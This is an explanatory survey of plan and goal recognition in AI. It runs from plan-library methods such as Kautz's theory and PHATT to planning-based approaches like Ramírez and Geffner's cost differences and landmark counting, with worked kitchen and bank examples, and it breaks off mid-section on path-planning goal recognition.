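# Plan Recognition and Goal Inference for Human Collaborators: Inferring What a Person Will Need Before They Ask

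## What it means to infer a person's goal and plan

Plan recognition is the problem of inferring what a person is trying to achieve, and by what steps, from a few of their actions or words. Goal recognition is the narrower task of identifying only the goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on these problems since the 1970s, for uses such as story understanding, computer interfaces, smart homes, and help for people with disabilities. The literature calls the person the "actor" and the system watching them the "observer". An observer that also helps the actor is an "assistant", and a good assistant can help before being asked.

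People infer each other's goals and plans all day, mostly without noticing. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. A bystander comes up with such explanations from a single turn, and any of them could be wrong.

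Plan recognition entered AI as a problem shared with psychology. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented a system named BELIEVER as a psychological theory of how human observers understand what others do. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026), a tutorial for the AAAI conference, still quotes the 1978 paper's definition of the problem. The input is a sequence of actions by an actor, and the output is the actor's goal and a plan that organizes the actions and shows which subgoal each one served.

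Schmidt's *Understanding Human Action*, an earlier account of the same project, defines a plan as a set of beliefs about how to reach a goal, not just a well-ordered sequence of actions. The observer attributes these beliefs to the actor to explain the actions. This is difficult because an action can make a second one possible without being done for the sake of the second. Someone who steps into a bank to get out of the rain is now in a position to rob it, but did not go in for that purpose. Schmidt remarks that many more people would be in jail if observers ignored this distinction. Observers also cannot see beliefs directly, so they can only gather reasons for and against attributing them and settle on a coherent set of reasons.

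### The parts of the problem

*A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira) gives the usual formal definition of a goal recognition task, which consists of a domain, a starting state, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations. The domain models how the world works, most commonly by listing the facts that can be true and the actions that can change them, along with each action's preconditions, effects and cost. A planning problem has the same domain and starting state but only one goal, and the task is to find actions that reach it. Recognition starts from some of the actions and looks for the goal, which is why Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, calls it the inverse problem.

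Suppose a kitchen has two cupboards, with tea in the left one and coffee and pasta in the right. A person comes in who may want to make tea, coffee or pasta. Before the person does anything, the observer gives these goals probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then the person opens the left cupboard.

Here the domain covers opening cupboards, taking things out and preparing them. In the starting state, both cupboards are shut. The candidate goals are tea, coffee and pasta, and there is one observation so far. Tea looks likely, but how likely depends on how often someone who wants coffee or pasta opens the wrong cupboard, which the four-part definition doesn't specify.

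Real observations have gaps. Freedman and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, list some ordinary reasons: the observer might "blink", the sensors might not register a certain kind of action, or a transcript might mention only the key events. Meneguzzi and Pereira separate missing observations, where an action leaves no trace, from noisy ones, where the record shows something that did not happen. A camera facing the cupboards misses the filling of the kettle, while one that confuses the left door with the right records a false event, which can do more damage than a missing one. Even a perfect sensor cannot record steps that the person has yet to take. Those steps matter most to an assistant, since Kautz names predicting an agent's actions as a primary motive for plan recognition.

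Most formulations assume, questionably, that the person's true goal is on the list of candidates. Suppose the person in the kitchen wants the sugar, which sits next to the tea. An observer whose three candidate goals include tea but not sugar will infer "tea" with some confidence. Freedman and Zilberstein point out that it is hard even to define the case in which no candidate is right. Some algorithms return a probability for each candidate, and a nearly even spread is a sign of ambiguity, but each probability is relative only to the other candidates on the list.

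The domain reflects what the observer believes, and the actor may believe something different. A guest may think the coffee is in the left cupboard when the observer thinks it is elsewhere. *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, a paper from the research institute SRI, drops the assumption that the two sets of beliefs match. Its demonstration system answered questions about computer mail. A user whose plan cannot work needs an answer that addresses the mistaken belief, and a system that assumes users share its beliefs has no principled way to produce one.

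### Activity, goal, plan and next action

Researchers have used "plan recognition" for several different tasks. Mirsky and colleagues separate three of them by what goes in and what comes out.

Activity recognition takes raw sensor data and labels each stretch of time, for example marking one stretch of video as a throw-in and another as a pass. This is difficult because the data is noisy. Goal recognition usually takes a sequence of discrete actions and returns a goal or a probability for each goal. This is difficult because the same action is evidence for several goals. Plan recognition takes the same input as goal recognition and returns a structure, which can include the steps already done, the steps still to come and the goal they serve. In the tutorial's example, someone defending a computer network against a break-in wants to know both what the intruder is after and how far the intruder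 has got. Given observations o, the three tasks estimate P(a | o), P(G | o) and P(π | o), which are the probabilities of an activity, a goal and a complete plan.

Freedman and Zilberstein express the same division as everyday questions about what the agent is doing at the moment, what it is doing overall, and why it is doing this. They also describe prediction, a task in which the hypotheses are the possible next actions or next states.

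An observer can sometimes predict a person's next action without knowing their goal. Tea and coffee both need hot water, so an observer who can't tell which one the person wants may still be sure that they will need the kettle next, and may fill it. An observer can also be certain that a person wants to cook pasta without knowing whether they will start with the sauce or the water. The distinction between predicting actions and recognizing goals matters for an assistant because some help is useful under every goal that is still possible.

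The borders between the tasks depend on the level of description. In an example from *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review from the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, going to the bakery is an action if the goal is to get bread, and a goal if the actions are leaving the house and walking down the street. Getting bread is in turn one step towards having lunch. So whoever builds an assistant has to choose a level of goal at which help makes sense.

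Many papers use the term "intent recognition" instead. Mirsky and colleagues advise against it because philosophers, soldiers and the general public each understand it differently.

### Bayes' rule, Boltzmann rationality and the POMDP

Three pieces of mathematics recur throughout this field. The first, Bayes' rule, says how to revise a probability when evidence arrives. For a goal G and observations O it reads:

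P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of these observations if G were the goal. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(O), so that the results for all the goals add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of the goal given the observations.

An example from Kautz illustrates the rule. Someone fetches a gun, and the observer knows of only two plans that begin this way, hunting and robbing a bank. If hunting trips outnumber robberies by a thousand to one, fetching the gun does not change those odds, because both plans require it. The person then goes to a bank. Every bank robber does this, and if one hunter in fifty does too, to cash a cheque on the way, the odds in favour of hunting fall to 20 to 1. The probability of a robbery has risen almost fiftyfold but is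 still below 5%. Kautz's own method was purely logical and could not use such numbers. He considered it a major strength of the probabilistic approach that it can treat some plans as more likely than others from the start.

The likelihood usually comes from an assumption about how people choose their actions. The simplest assumption is that the actor always takes the most efficient route to the goal. Meneguzzi and Pereira suggest that perfect or near-perfect rationality is probably the most common assumption in the field. It is common because a goal can have infinitely many plans, most of them full of pointless detours, and without some preference among them nearly any behaviour fits nearly any goal. But people do take detours, and an observer that assumes perfect efficiency will permanently rule out the true goal if the person opens one wrong cupboard door.

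Boltzmann rationality is the standard way to soften this. It keeps the preference for cheap plans and makes it a matter of degree:

P(plan | G) is proportional to e^(−β × cost of the plan)

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the more efficient plan. Suppose one plan takes 10 steps and another takes 12. With β at 0, the person is equally likely to follow either. With β at 1, the shorter plan is about 7 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4), and with β at 3, about 400 times. To get the likelihood of some observations under a goal, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the plans for that goal that are consistent with them. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the prior probability of each goal to give its probability after the observations. Baker and colleagues base their account of human judgement on a similar idea: people expect one another to plan "approximately rationally"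 given what they believe, and use that expectation to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour.

In the kitchen, a person who wants coffee can open the left cupboard, but this is less likely because the detour takes extra effort. The parameter β treats every departure from the most efficient plan as random error, so no value of β gives a good description of a guest who opens the left cupboard because they believe the coffee is there.

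The third piece is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of how to act when part of the situation is hidden. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the observations that each state tends to produce, and a reward for good outcomes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Because the decision-maker cannot see the true state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. A solution is a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every belief.

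For an assistant, the main hidden part of the state is the person's goal. The assistant's actions can include fetching the milk, asking a question and doing nothing. Asking a question doesn't change anything in the kitchen, but it can be part of a good policy because the answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty when it chooses later actions. The same model also fits a person with incomplete knowledge, such as someone searching the cupboards for coffee. Only small POMDPs can be solved exactly, so in practice a POMDP often defines what an assistant should do, and working systems approximate it.

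### The actor's attitude and the observer's freedom to act

Recognition problems also differ in how the actor relates to the observer. Kautz credits the terms "keyhole" and "intended" recognition to 1981 work by Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or ignores it, like a person seen through a keyhole. In intended recognition, the actor speaks or acts so that the observer will understand. The three researchers were interested in conversation, and *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) starts from the fact that people who question a system expect it to respond to goals they have not stated. Later writers added adversarial recognition, in which the actor tries to hide the goal or mislead the observer.

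A passive observer only interprets the evidence it receives, while an active one also moves, looks, asks or changes the setting to learn the goal sooner. This distinction is independent of whether the actor ignores the observer, but the literature sometimes combines the two. The Bozen-Bolzano review reserves "keyhole" for cases in which the actor ignores the observer and the observer does nothing to make recognition easier. That leaves no term for a robot that moves to get a better view of someone who is ignoring it.

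That robot is an active observer doing keyhole recognition. If a fixed camera replaced it, the recognition would be passive, which is the setting most algorithms assume. The person doesn't have to do anything for the camera, but also does nothing to make their plan easier to recognize.

Speech adds cases in which the actor intends to be understood. Schmidt describes someone who asks a colleague whether he drove to work today, to lead up to asking for a ride home. A listener who infers this goal can offer the ride at once. The listener is passive, since the speaker supplies all the evidence, but that evidence is richer than seeing someone open a cupboard door, because the speaker chose the words for this listener. If the listener replies "Do you need a lift?", the recognition becomes active, and the speaker only has to say yes. An assistant's question can also change the actor's attitude.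 If the robot asks "Tea?", a person who was ignoring it will usually answer with the intention of being understood.

Adversarial actors matter less to a helper, but they sometimes matter. For example, someone baking a surprise cake has good reason to keep the household's assistant from announcing it. Meneguzzi and Pereira warn that many of the best current algorithms are easy to mislead because they assume so little about the actor's attitude.

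In all these settings, an assistant has to observe the person, infer the goal, predict the plan, find what is missing, and decide whether to help. Mirsky and colleagues borrow a breakfast scene from Levine and Williams (2014) that shows each step. Alice and her robot will make either coffee, which takes a mug and ground beans, or juice, which takes a glass and pressed oranges. When Alice reaches for a mug, the robot infers that the goal is coffee, predicts that she will need ground beans, and sees that the beans are still whole. It can grind them now, ask her first, or wait.

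## Matching actions to a library of known plans

Alice's robot can predict that she will need ground beans if someone has already told it how people make coffee. A plan library stores this kind of knowledge as a list of goals, each with the steps a person can take to achieve it. The observer recognizes a plan by finding the entries that fit what the person has done so far.

Henry Kautz and James Allen published a general theory of matching actions to known plans in 1986, and Kautz explained it at length in his 1991 chapter. Later researchers mostly define their methods by what they keep from this theory and what they change.

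### Kautz's theory

Kautz treats both plans and actions as "events" and arranges them in a hierarchy with two kinds of link. One connects a general event to more specific versions of it. For example, making spaghetti is a way of making noodles. The other connects an event to its parts. Making a pasta dish, for instance, consists of making noodles, making a sauce and boiling the noodles. An event that is not part of anything larger is an "End event", or top-level plan. Recognizing a plan means describing the End events behind the observed actions.

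His smallest example has four End events:

- Going hiking includes a trip to the woods.
- Hunting includes getting a gun and a trip to the woods.
- Robbing a bank includes getting a gun and a trip to the bank.
- Cashing a cheque includes a trip to the bank.

Suppose an observer sees someone get a gun. The observer can't yet deduce the person's plan, because the hierarchy implies that hunters get guns, but not that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz rejects adding a rule that anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank is robbing it, because the observer would have to see every step before concluding anything, which defeats the purpose of predicting what comes next. The rule would also misidentify a hunter who stops to cash a cheque as a robber.

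His solution is to assume that the hierarchy is complete. If hunting and robbery are the only listed plans that include getting a gun, then whoever gets a gun is doing one or the other:

GetGun → Hunt or RobBank

GoToBank → CashCheque or RobBank

Suppose the person then goes to the bank. The two rules still do not imply a robbery, since hunting could explain the gun and cashing a cheque could explain the trip to the bank. So Kautz adds a preference for the smallest number of End events consistent with the observations. Robbery alone explains both actions, so the observer concludes that a robbery is under way. If the observer learns from another source that the person is not robbing the bank, at least two End events are needed, and the conclusion becomes hunting and cashing a cheque.

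Kautz's cooking example shows how much an observer can predict before identifying the plan. The observer knows that the cook will not make Alfredo sauce, perhaps because there is no cream, and sees the cook making some kind of noodles. In this small library, noodles are used only in pasta dishes, and every pasta dish involves boiling, so the observer can already predict that the cook will boil water, and a helper could put it on. Two of the library's three pasta dishes don't use Alfredo sauce, and both use spaghetti, so the noodles must be spaghetti even though the sauce is still unknown. The cook then starts a marinara sauce, which goes with either spaghetti or chicken. If the cook is making only one dish, it must be spaghetti marinara.

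These deductions use two more assumptions. The first is that the listed varieties of an event are the only ones. Otherwise, ruling out Alfredo sauce would not narrow the choice to two dishes. The second is that kinds of event do not overlap unless the hierarchy provides for it, so a pasta dish cannot also be a meat dish. Kautz points out that adding meat ravioli to the cookbook would violate the second assumption. All his conclusions depend on the list being accurate.

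### Why the fewest plans can be the wrong ones

Kautz notes that medical diagnosis has the same form as plan recognition, with diseases in place of plans and symptoms in place of actions. The comparison also suggests a problem with preferring the explanation that uses the fewest plans, since a patient with two symptoms may well have two common complaints rather than the one rare disease that would explain both.

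The gun example has the same problem once each plan has a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that on any given day a person goes hunting with probability 0.01, cashes a cheque with probability 0.05 and robs a bank with probability 0.00001. If hunting and cashing a cheque are independent, the probability of both on the same day is:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is 50 times the probability of a robbery. Both explanations fully account for the gun and the trip to the bank, so the observations don't change the ratio. An observer who prefers the fewest plans will still infer a robbery, and will be wrong about 98% of the time.

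The preference for explanations with fewer plans has some basis. If every plan had the same probability p, a pair of independent plans would have probability p², so a single plan would be 1/p times as likely as the pair. With p at 0.01, it would be 100 times as likely. Counting plans is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the plans are about equally common, but a bad one when one of them, such as a bank robbery, is much rarer than the others.

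Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman argued in 1993 that plan recognition should use Bayesian inference for this reason. In *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013, first presented in 1999), Goldman, Geib and Miller summarize the argument that Bayesian inference favours the smaller explanation when the hypotheses are equally likely, and can choose between explanations of the same size when one is more probable.

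Kautz saw that probabilities are difficult to use because a language rich enough to describe plans in detail can describe infinitely many of them, and no program can store a probability for each. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, Charniak and Goldman (1991) describe a program that uses rules to build a Bayesian network from a store of general facts. The network is a graph that records how the probability of each statement depends on others, and the program evaluates it to find the most probable plans. Someone still has to supply the probabilities. A household assistant could estimate some by counting how often a resident makes tea, but it will have little data on a guest.

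### Plans as sentences

A plan library looks a lot like a grammar. A grammar might have a rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and a library might have a rule that a pasta dish consists of noodles, sauce and boiling. The observed actions correspond to words, so a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, would return the structure of the plan.

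Marc Vilain used the resemblance between plan recognition and parsing in 1990 to study how hard Kautz and Allen's problem is. Goldman and colleagues say he was not proposing parsing as a working method. They argue that it suits plans badly because many plans leave the order of some steps open and people often pursue several plans at once.

An ordinary grammar fixes the order of the words in each rule, so a plan whose steps can happen in any order needs a separate rule for every ordering, which means 6 rules for three steps and 720 for six. People also carry out several plans at once. *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting* (Geib, Maraist and Goldman, 2008) describes a person who is looking after a small child, doing the laundry and cleaning the kitchen. Grammars for language don't have to handle this kind of mixing, because people speak one sentence at a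 time. Standard parsers also usually expect a whole sentence, but a helper needs to recognize a plan before the person finishes it.

### The steps a person could take next

Goldman and colleagues wanted software that would help operators of industrial plants in a crisis. Their model describes how a person carries out plans, and the observer reasons backwards from it.

The person first chooses one or more goals and a method for each. These choices determine the "pending set", which contains every step the person could take immediately. When the person does a step from the set, that step is removed and any steps it enables are added. To explain the observed actions, the observer works out which initial choices could have led to them and how probable each was. The observer can handle steps that may be done in any order, because they are in the pending set together.

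One example is an imaginary space station. One way to increase the power supply is to open access panel 1 and start generator B. One way to raise the oxygen level is to take the same two steps and then start the oxygen generator. To raise the temperature, the operator checks the current temperature and then turns up the thermostat.

Suppose the operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature. If people check the temperature only for a reason, the operator must want to raise it, and must also want power or oxygen or both. Under the model, starting generator B and turning up the thermostat each have a probability of 0.47 of being the next action. So an assistant can be about 95% sure that the operator will do one of these two next, even though it can't yet tell whether the operator wants power or oxygen.

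Plant operators glance at their instruments when they have nothing else to do, so the model lets the library's author mark an action, such as checking the temperature, as something people may do for its own sake. If idle checks are common, a check is weak evidence that the operator wants more heat, and an assistant that ignored this would turn up the thermostat after every check.

The pending set also lets the observer learn from steps that the person has not taken. Suppose the operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B. Power and oxygen are now equally likely goals, at 0.64 each (the two add up to more than 1 because the operator may want both). The operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat without starting the oxygen generator. The probability that the operator wants more oxygen falls to 0.48 after the temperature check and 0.31 after the thermostat change.

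A simplified calculation shows why. If the operator wanted oxygen as well as heat, two steps were pending: checking the temperature and starting the oxygen generator. The model treats pending steps as equally likely, so the check had a probability of one half. If the operator had only heat left to deal with, the check was the only pending step and had a probability of 1. So each time the operator does something other than start the generator, the odds that they want oxygen halve, and the published figures fall at about this rate. Kautz's logic and Charniak and Goldman's network could not support this inference because neither could represent that an action has not happened yet.

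This inference is only safe if the sensors would have caught the missing step. If the camera briefly cuts out while the operator starts the oxygen generator, the system will assign increasing probability to the wrong plan. People also don't choose their next step at random. A cook may intend to make the sauce but wait until the pasta is nearly done. One alternative from Goldman and colleagues is to make a step more likely the longer it has been pending, but their examples use equal probabilities.

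The most useful part of the model for an assistant may be how it treats the assistant's own actions. In one of the paper's examples, two plans begin with the same step and then diverge. Once the person has taken that step, each plan has a probability of 0.67. If the person then takes the second step of one plan, that plan becomes certain and the other drops to 0.33. If the assistant takes that second step instead, both stay at 0.67, because the assistant's action is not evidence of what the person wants. It does change what the person can do next, so the model adds the plan's third step to the pending set. The method comes from Judea Pearl's theory of interventions, which distinguishes seeing an event from causing it. Without such a rule, an assistant would become surer of any guess it acted on, so Alice's robot would treat the beans it had ground itself as evidence that she wanted coffee.

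### The number of possible explanations

Christopher Geib and Goldman turned the model into an algorithm named PHATT, which they described in full in 2009. In PHATT, an explanation is a set of plans, most of them unfinished, that together account for every action observed. When a new action arrives, PHATT tests whether it could continue each unfinished plan or start a new one, and keeps a separate copy of the explanation for each possibility that works.

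Three factors multiply to give the probability of an explanation together with the observations:

P(explanation, observations) = (priors of its goals) × (probabilities of the methods chosen) × (probability of each step, given the steps available)

The probability of a goal is the total probability of the explanations that include it, divided by the total probability of all explanations. Geib and colleagues use the simplest version, in which all methods for a goal are equally likely and so are all available steps.

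The number of copies can make recognition slow. In 2008, Geib and colleagues timed PHATT on artificial libraries with 100 goals. Each test gave it the nine steps of one complete plan, with no noise. When the library fixed the order of all the steps, PHATT took 41 milliseconds on average. When the steps could come in any order, it had not finished after several minutes. Their new algorithm, Yappr, handled the unordered case in about 16 seconds. It saves time by storing only the unfinished part of each plan, so the copies are smaller, but there are just as many of them. Computers are much faster now, but the number of explanations can still grow exponentially with the number of actions, so a faster machine can handle only a few more steps.

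Real libraries can be worse than artificial ones. Mirsky, Galun and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries*, ran PHATT on a library for TinkerPlots, a program that schoolchildren use to learn statistics by building models and drawing samples from them. PHATT produced 6,000 explanations for four actions by a student, partly because the library is highly recursive, meaning that a plan can contain smaller versions of itself, in this test up to a limit of three. No teacher could use that many explanations, but an observer that can ask questions could eliminate many of them.

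A rival algorithm, SBR, returned two explanations for the same number of actions. It builds one map of all the plans in advance and marks where the person might be. Processing each new action then takes little computation, and SBR can identify what the person may be doing now without reconstructing the earlier steps. That quick answer can conflict with the person's earlier actions, so SBR has a slower procedure for finding a consistent history. The version in the comparison also could not follow a person who leaves one plan for another and then returns to the first. In tests on artificial libraries, such interleaving appeared in only 62 of 1,091 runs, but the generator of those libraries was not designed to imitate a household. Someone making dinner will put the pasta water on, chop vegetables for a salad and go back to the pasta, so a household assistant needs to be able to follow interleaved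 plans.

### Plans that nobody wrote down

When library matching works, it identifies the person's goal, how far they have got and which steps remain. Its output is a plan that a human can read and check. It needs no recordings of people at work, so it can be used from the first day.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the library, and the observer cannot recognize a plan that is not in it. Kautz openly accepted this limit and meant his theory for "stereotypical behavior", not "truly unique and idiosyncratic behavior". If the program could invent plans by chaining actions together, it would have an infinite number to search, so he preferred to leave plan invention until someone had found a way to control the search.

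The effect of a missing plan depends on the method. Kautz's method assumes the plan library is complete, so if hunting and bank robbery are the only listed plans that involve getting a gun, it concludes that a person taking a gun to a repair shop is doing one of the two. Geib and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing any action to count as a goal in itself. Yappr can then explain the trip to the repair shop as a series of unrelated actions, at a low probability, and keep running. But it can't predict what the person will do next, so it can't help until the person returns to a plan in the library.

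Plan libraries have lasted longest where the useful plans are few or someone has already written them down. Mirsky and colleagues list education, computer security, robotics and online commerce among the fields that use them. A teacher who sets a problem in TinkerPlots knows roughly what a solution involves, so software could match a student's actions against that solution and alert the teacher when the student goes off course. Emergency procedures in a control room are similar, since the operators are supposed to follow the manual.

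Homes have no manual listing the ways people do household tasks, so a hand-written plan library can miss some of them. Someone could spend an afternoon writing kitchen plans for tea, coffee and pasta and still leave out heating a mug of water in the microwave, as a guest might do. An observer with a description of what a microwave does could infer that this is a way to make tea.

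## Using a planner to score possible goals

A planner is a program that takes a model of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, and finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. Their observer needs only a model of the actions and a list of possible goals, and it generates the plans itself, including ones nobody has written down.

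### Keeping the goals that have a perfect plan

The 2009 method assumes that people waste no effort. The observer keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it includes the observed actions in the order they were seen, with any number of unseen actions in between. In the paper's example, someone starts in room A and could be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees them walk from A to B and, later, from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and at least one to K include both moves. No shortest route to C does, so the observer drops C.

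Ordinary planners take goals as input, but not observations, so Ramírez and Geffner turned each observation into an extra goal. The planner can meet the extra goal for "walked from F to G" only by making that move after the move from A to B. The observer then compares the lowest cost of reaching room I with the lowest cost of reaching it while also meeting the extra goals. If the costs are equal, the observations fit an optimal plan for reaching room I.

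A goal can only pass or fail this test. Rooms I and K both pass, so the observer can't tell which is more likely. A single wasted step also eliminates the true goal.

### Comparing two costs

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the pass-or-fail test with a probability. For each goal G, the planner now solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, at cost c(G, O), and the cheapest plan that does not, at cost c(G, not O). The score depends on the difference:

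Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

A large positive Δ means that the observed actions are a major detour for someone pursuing G. A negative Δ means that avoiding them would have been less efficient.

Boltzmann rationality turns these costs into probabilities. If the cheapest plan of each kind stands for all the plans of that kind, then:

P(O | G) is proportional to e^(−β × c(G, O))

P(not O | G) is proportional to e^(−β × c(G, not O))

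The person either does the observed actions or doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing the first expression by the sum of both gives the likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

Suppose that every action in the kitchen with two cupboards costs 1 and that making anything takes three actions: opening a cupboard, taking out an ingredient and preparing it. The person opens the left cupboard, which holds the tea. Someone who wants coffee or pasta now needs four actions in total instead of three, so Δ is 1 and, with β at 1, the likelihood is 0.27 for both goals. Nobody can make tea without opening the left cupboard, so the cost of avoiding it is infinite, Δ is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1. With the earlier priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the posterior is 0.71 for tea, 0.19 for coffee and 0.10 for pasta. With β at 3, the posterior for tea rises to 0.93.

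The paper's example, Noisy Walk, has an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, A to F. A walker starts in the middle of the bottom row. Straight moves have length 1 and diagonal moves have length √2. The walker wanders before reaching E. The path doesn't match a shortest route to any of the six goals, so the 2009 method would reject them all.

After step 6, the cheapest route to A that includes the walk so far costs 7 + 3√2, and the cheapest that does not costs 1 + 5√2. These are about 11.24 and 8.07, so Δ for A is about 3.17. For C, Δ is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With β at 1:

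P(O | A) = 1 / (1 + e^3.17) ≈ 0.04

P(O | C) = 1 / (1 + e^0.83) ≈ 0.30

If the two goals were equally likely at the start, C is now about 7.5 times as likely as A. With β at 3, the same evidence would make C about 1,000 times as likely, so an observer's confidence depends heavily on the chosen value of β. The true goal, E, leads alone only after step 11. A, B and C lead until step 3, and C and D lead after step 7, so an assistant that acted on the early leaders would have prepared for the wrong goal.

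The formula is approximate because it counts only the best plan of each kind. Ramírez and Geffner describe a goal with four plans of equal cost, only one of which includes the observed actions. The likelihood should be one quarter, but Δ is 0, so the formula gives one half. They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost. Household tasks often fail to meet the second condition, since a cook can usually fetch the ingredients in any order at the same cost.

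### How long the planner takes

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems. For each problem, they generated a plan for a hidden goal, gave the method between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions, and checked whether it ranked the hidden goal as most likely or tied for most likely. In Block Words, the actor stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Each possible goal needs two runs of the planner, so one recognition problem requires solving 40 planning problems.

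In the kitchen problems, the actor's goal is breakfast, lunch or dinner, and the observer sees only which objects the actor takes and which appliances they use. The table shows the results when the observer sees half of the actions. One planner guarantees an optimal plan. The other, LAMA, is faster but doesn't guarantee one, and the researchers ran it in two ways.

| Planner | Block Words: time | Hit rate | Goals tied for first | Kitchen: time | Hit rate | Goals tied for first |
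|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1,423 s | 100% | 2.23 | 219 s | 100% | 1.33 |
| LAMA, improving its plans for up to 240 s | 242 s | 100% | 2.23 | 81 s | 100% | 1.33 |
| LAMA, stopping at its first plan | 53 s | 54% | 1.23 | 0.7 s | 100% | 1.27 |

The greedy version, which stops at the first plan, misses nearly half of the hidden words because errors in the costs become errors in Δ. If one of the two plans is four steps longer than necessary, the odds change by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, when β is 1. The greedy version does well in the kitchen, which has only three goals. But Ramírez and Geffner built the kitchen model by hand from an existing plan library, so this result doesn't show that the method can recognize a way of cooking that isn't in the library.

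An assistant that needs 24 minutes to recognize a six-letter tower is too slow to help build it. Computers have become faster since 2010, but later researchers saved more time by running the planner less often or not at all.

### Counting landmarks

A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. Hot water is a landmark for making tea, but boiling the kettle is not if a microwave could heat the water instead. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes a method, first published in 2017, that scores each goal by counting how many of its landmarks the actor has reached.

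The program extracts the landmarks of every goal once. To test whether a fact is a landmark, it removes every action that could produce the fact and checks whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified version of the problem. When observations arrive, it marks as achieved any landmarks that appear among the preconditions and effects of the observed actions. It also marks those that must have come earlier, which fills some gaps in the record.

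Many goals have several parts, or subgoals. The program works out the fraction of landmarks reached for each subgoal and takes the average:

score(G) = (sum over subgoals g of: landmarks of g reached / all landmarks of g) / (number of subgoals)

Suppose the candidate words are RED, BED and SAD, and the observer sees the actor lift block E off block A and put it on block D. RED has four subgoals. R must have nothing on top of it (1 of 1 landmarks reached), E must be on D (3 of 3), R must be on E (1 of 3) and D must be on the table (1 of 3). RED's score is the average of these fractions, 0.67. BED scores 0.54 and SAD 0.58, so the program picks RED. The scores are not probabilities, and RED's score includes credit for R having nothing on top of it, which was already true before the actor moved.

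Pereira and colleagues ran their landmark-counting method and several others on problems from 15 domains. In the Blocks-World problems with half of the actions observed, landmark counting took about 0.2 seconds, while Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method took more than 20 minutes. When landmark counting returned only the top-scoring goals, it included the true goal 65.1% of the time and listed 1.09 goals on average. When it returned every goal within 0.2 of the top score, it included the true goal 98.7% of the time, but the average list grew to 6.11 of the 20 possible goals.

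Hit rates mean little without the number of goals returned. In the kitchen problems with 10% to 50% of the actions observed, the wider margin had a hit rate of 100% because it returned all three meals every time. In Blocks-World, a shortcut from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper, which estimates plans without searching for them, did better than the headline comparison suggests. It took 2.5 seconds and returned an average of 2.63 goals, with a hit rate of 97.9%. Two or three candidates after 2.5 seconds would probably be more useful to an assistant than six after a fifth of a second.

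Landmark counting is also weak early on, when an assistant could help most. When 10% of the actions in Blocks-World had been observed, the top-scoring goals included the true one only 39.9% of the time. Few of the observed actions are landmarks at that stage. Pereira and colleagues report that in most domains the method's accuracy is no better than that of rival methods when the observer sees 30% or less of the actions.

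The method works well when people act inefficiently, because it doesn't assume efficiency. A detour to the wrong cupboard doesn't lower the score for coffee. However, scores can never fall, so if someone takes out the tea, puts it back and reaches for the coffee, the score for tea stays as high as it was. The method also works poorly when one goal is a step towards another. If the possible goals include both "boil water" and "make tea", it will favour boiling water until the person takes a further step towards making tea.

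*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) compares stored landmarks to a language model's parameters because both require a lot of computation in advance so that later inferences require little.

### Where someone is walking

When each goal is a place, the calculation becomes much simpler. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), replaced the cost of the cheapest path that avoids the observations with the cost of the cheapest path of any kind:

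Δ = c(G, O) − c(G)

They proved that the simpler formula gives the same Δ as the 2010 formula except when every shortest path to the goal passes through the observed points. Suppose a walker who can't move diagonally has gone north from the start. Goal M is due north, and L and R are to the north-west and north-east. The shortest path to M takes 10 steps, and the shortest one that avoids the observed points takes 12, so the 2010 formula gives M a Δ of −2. It gives L and R a Δ of 0, because the walker can reach each of them in 15 steps with or without passing through the observed points. The 2010 formula therefore favours M, while the simpler one gives all three goals a Δ of 0.

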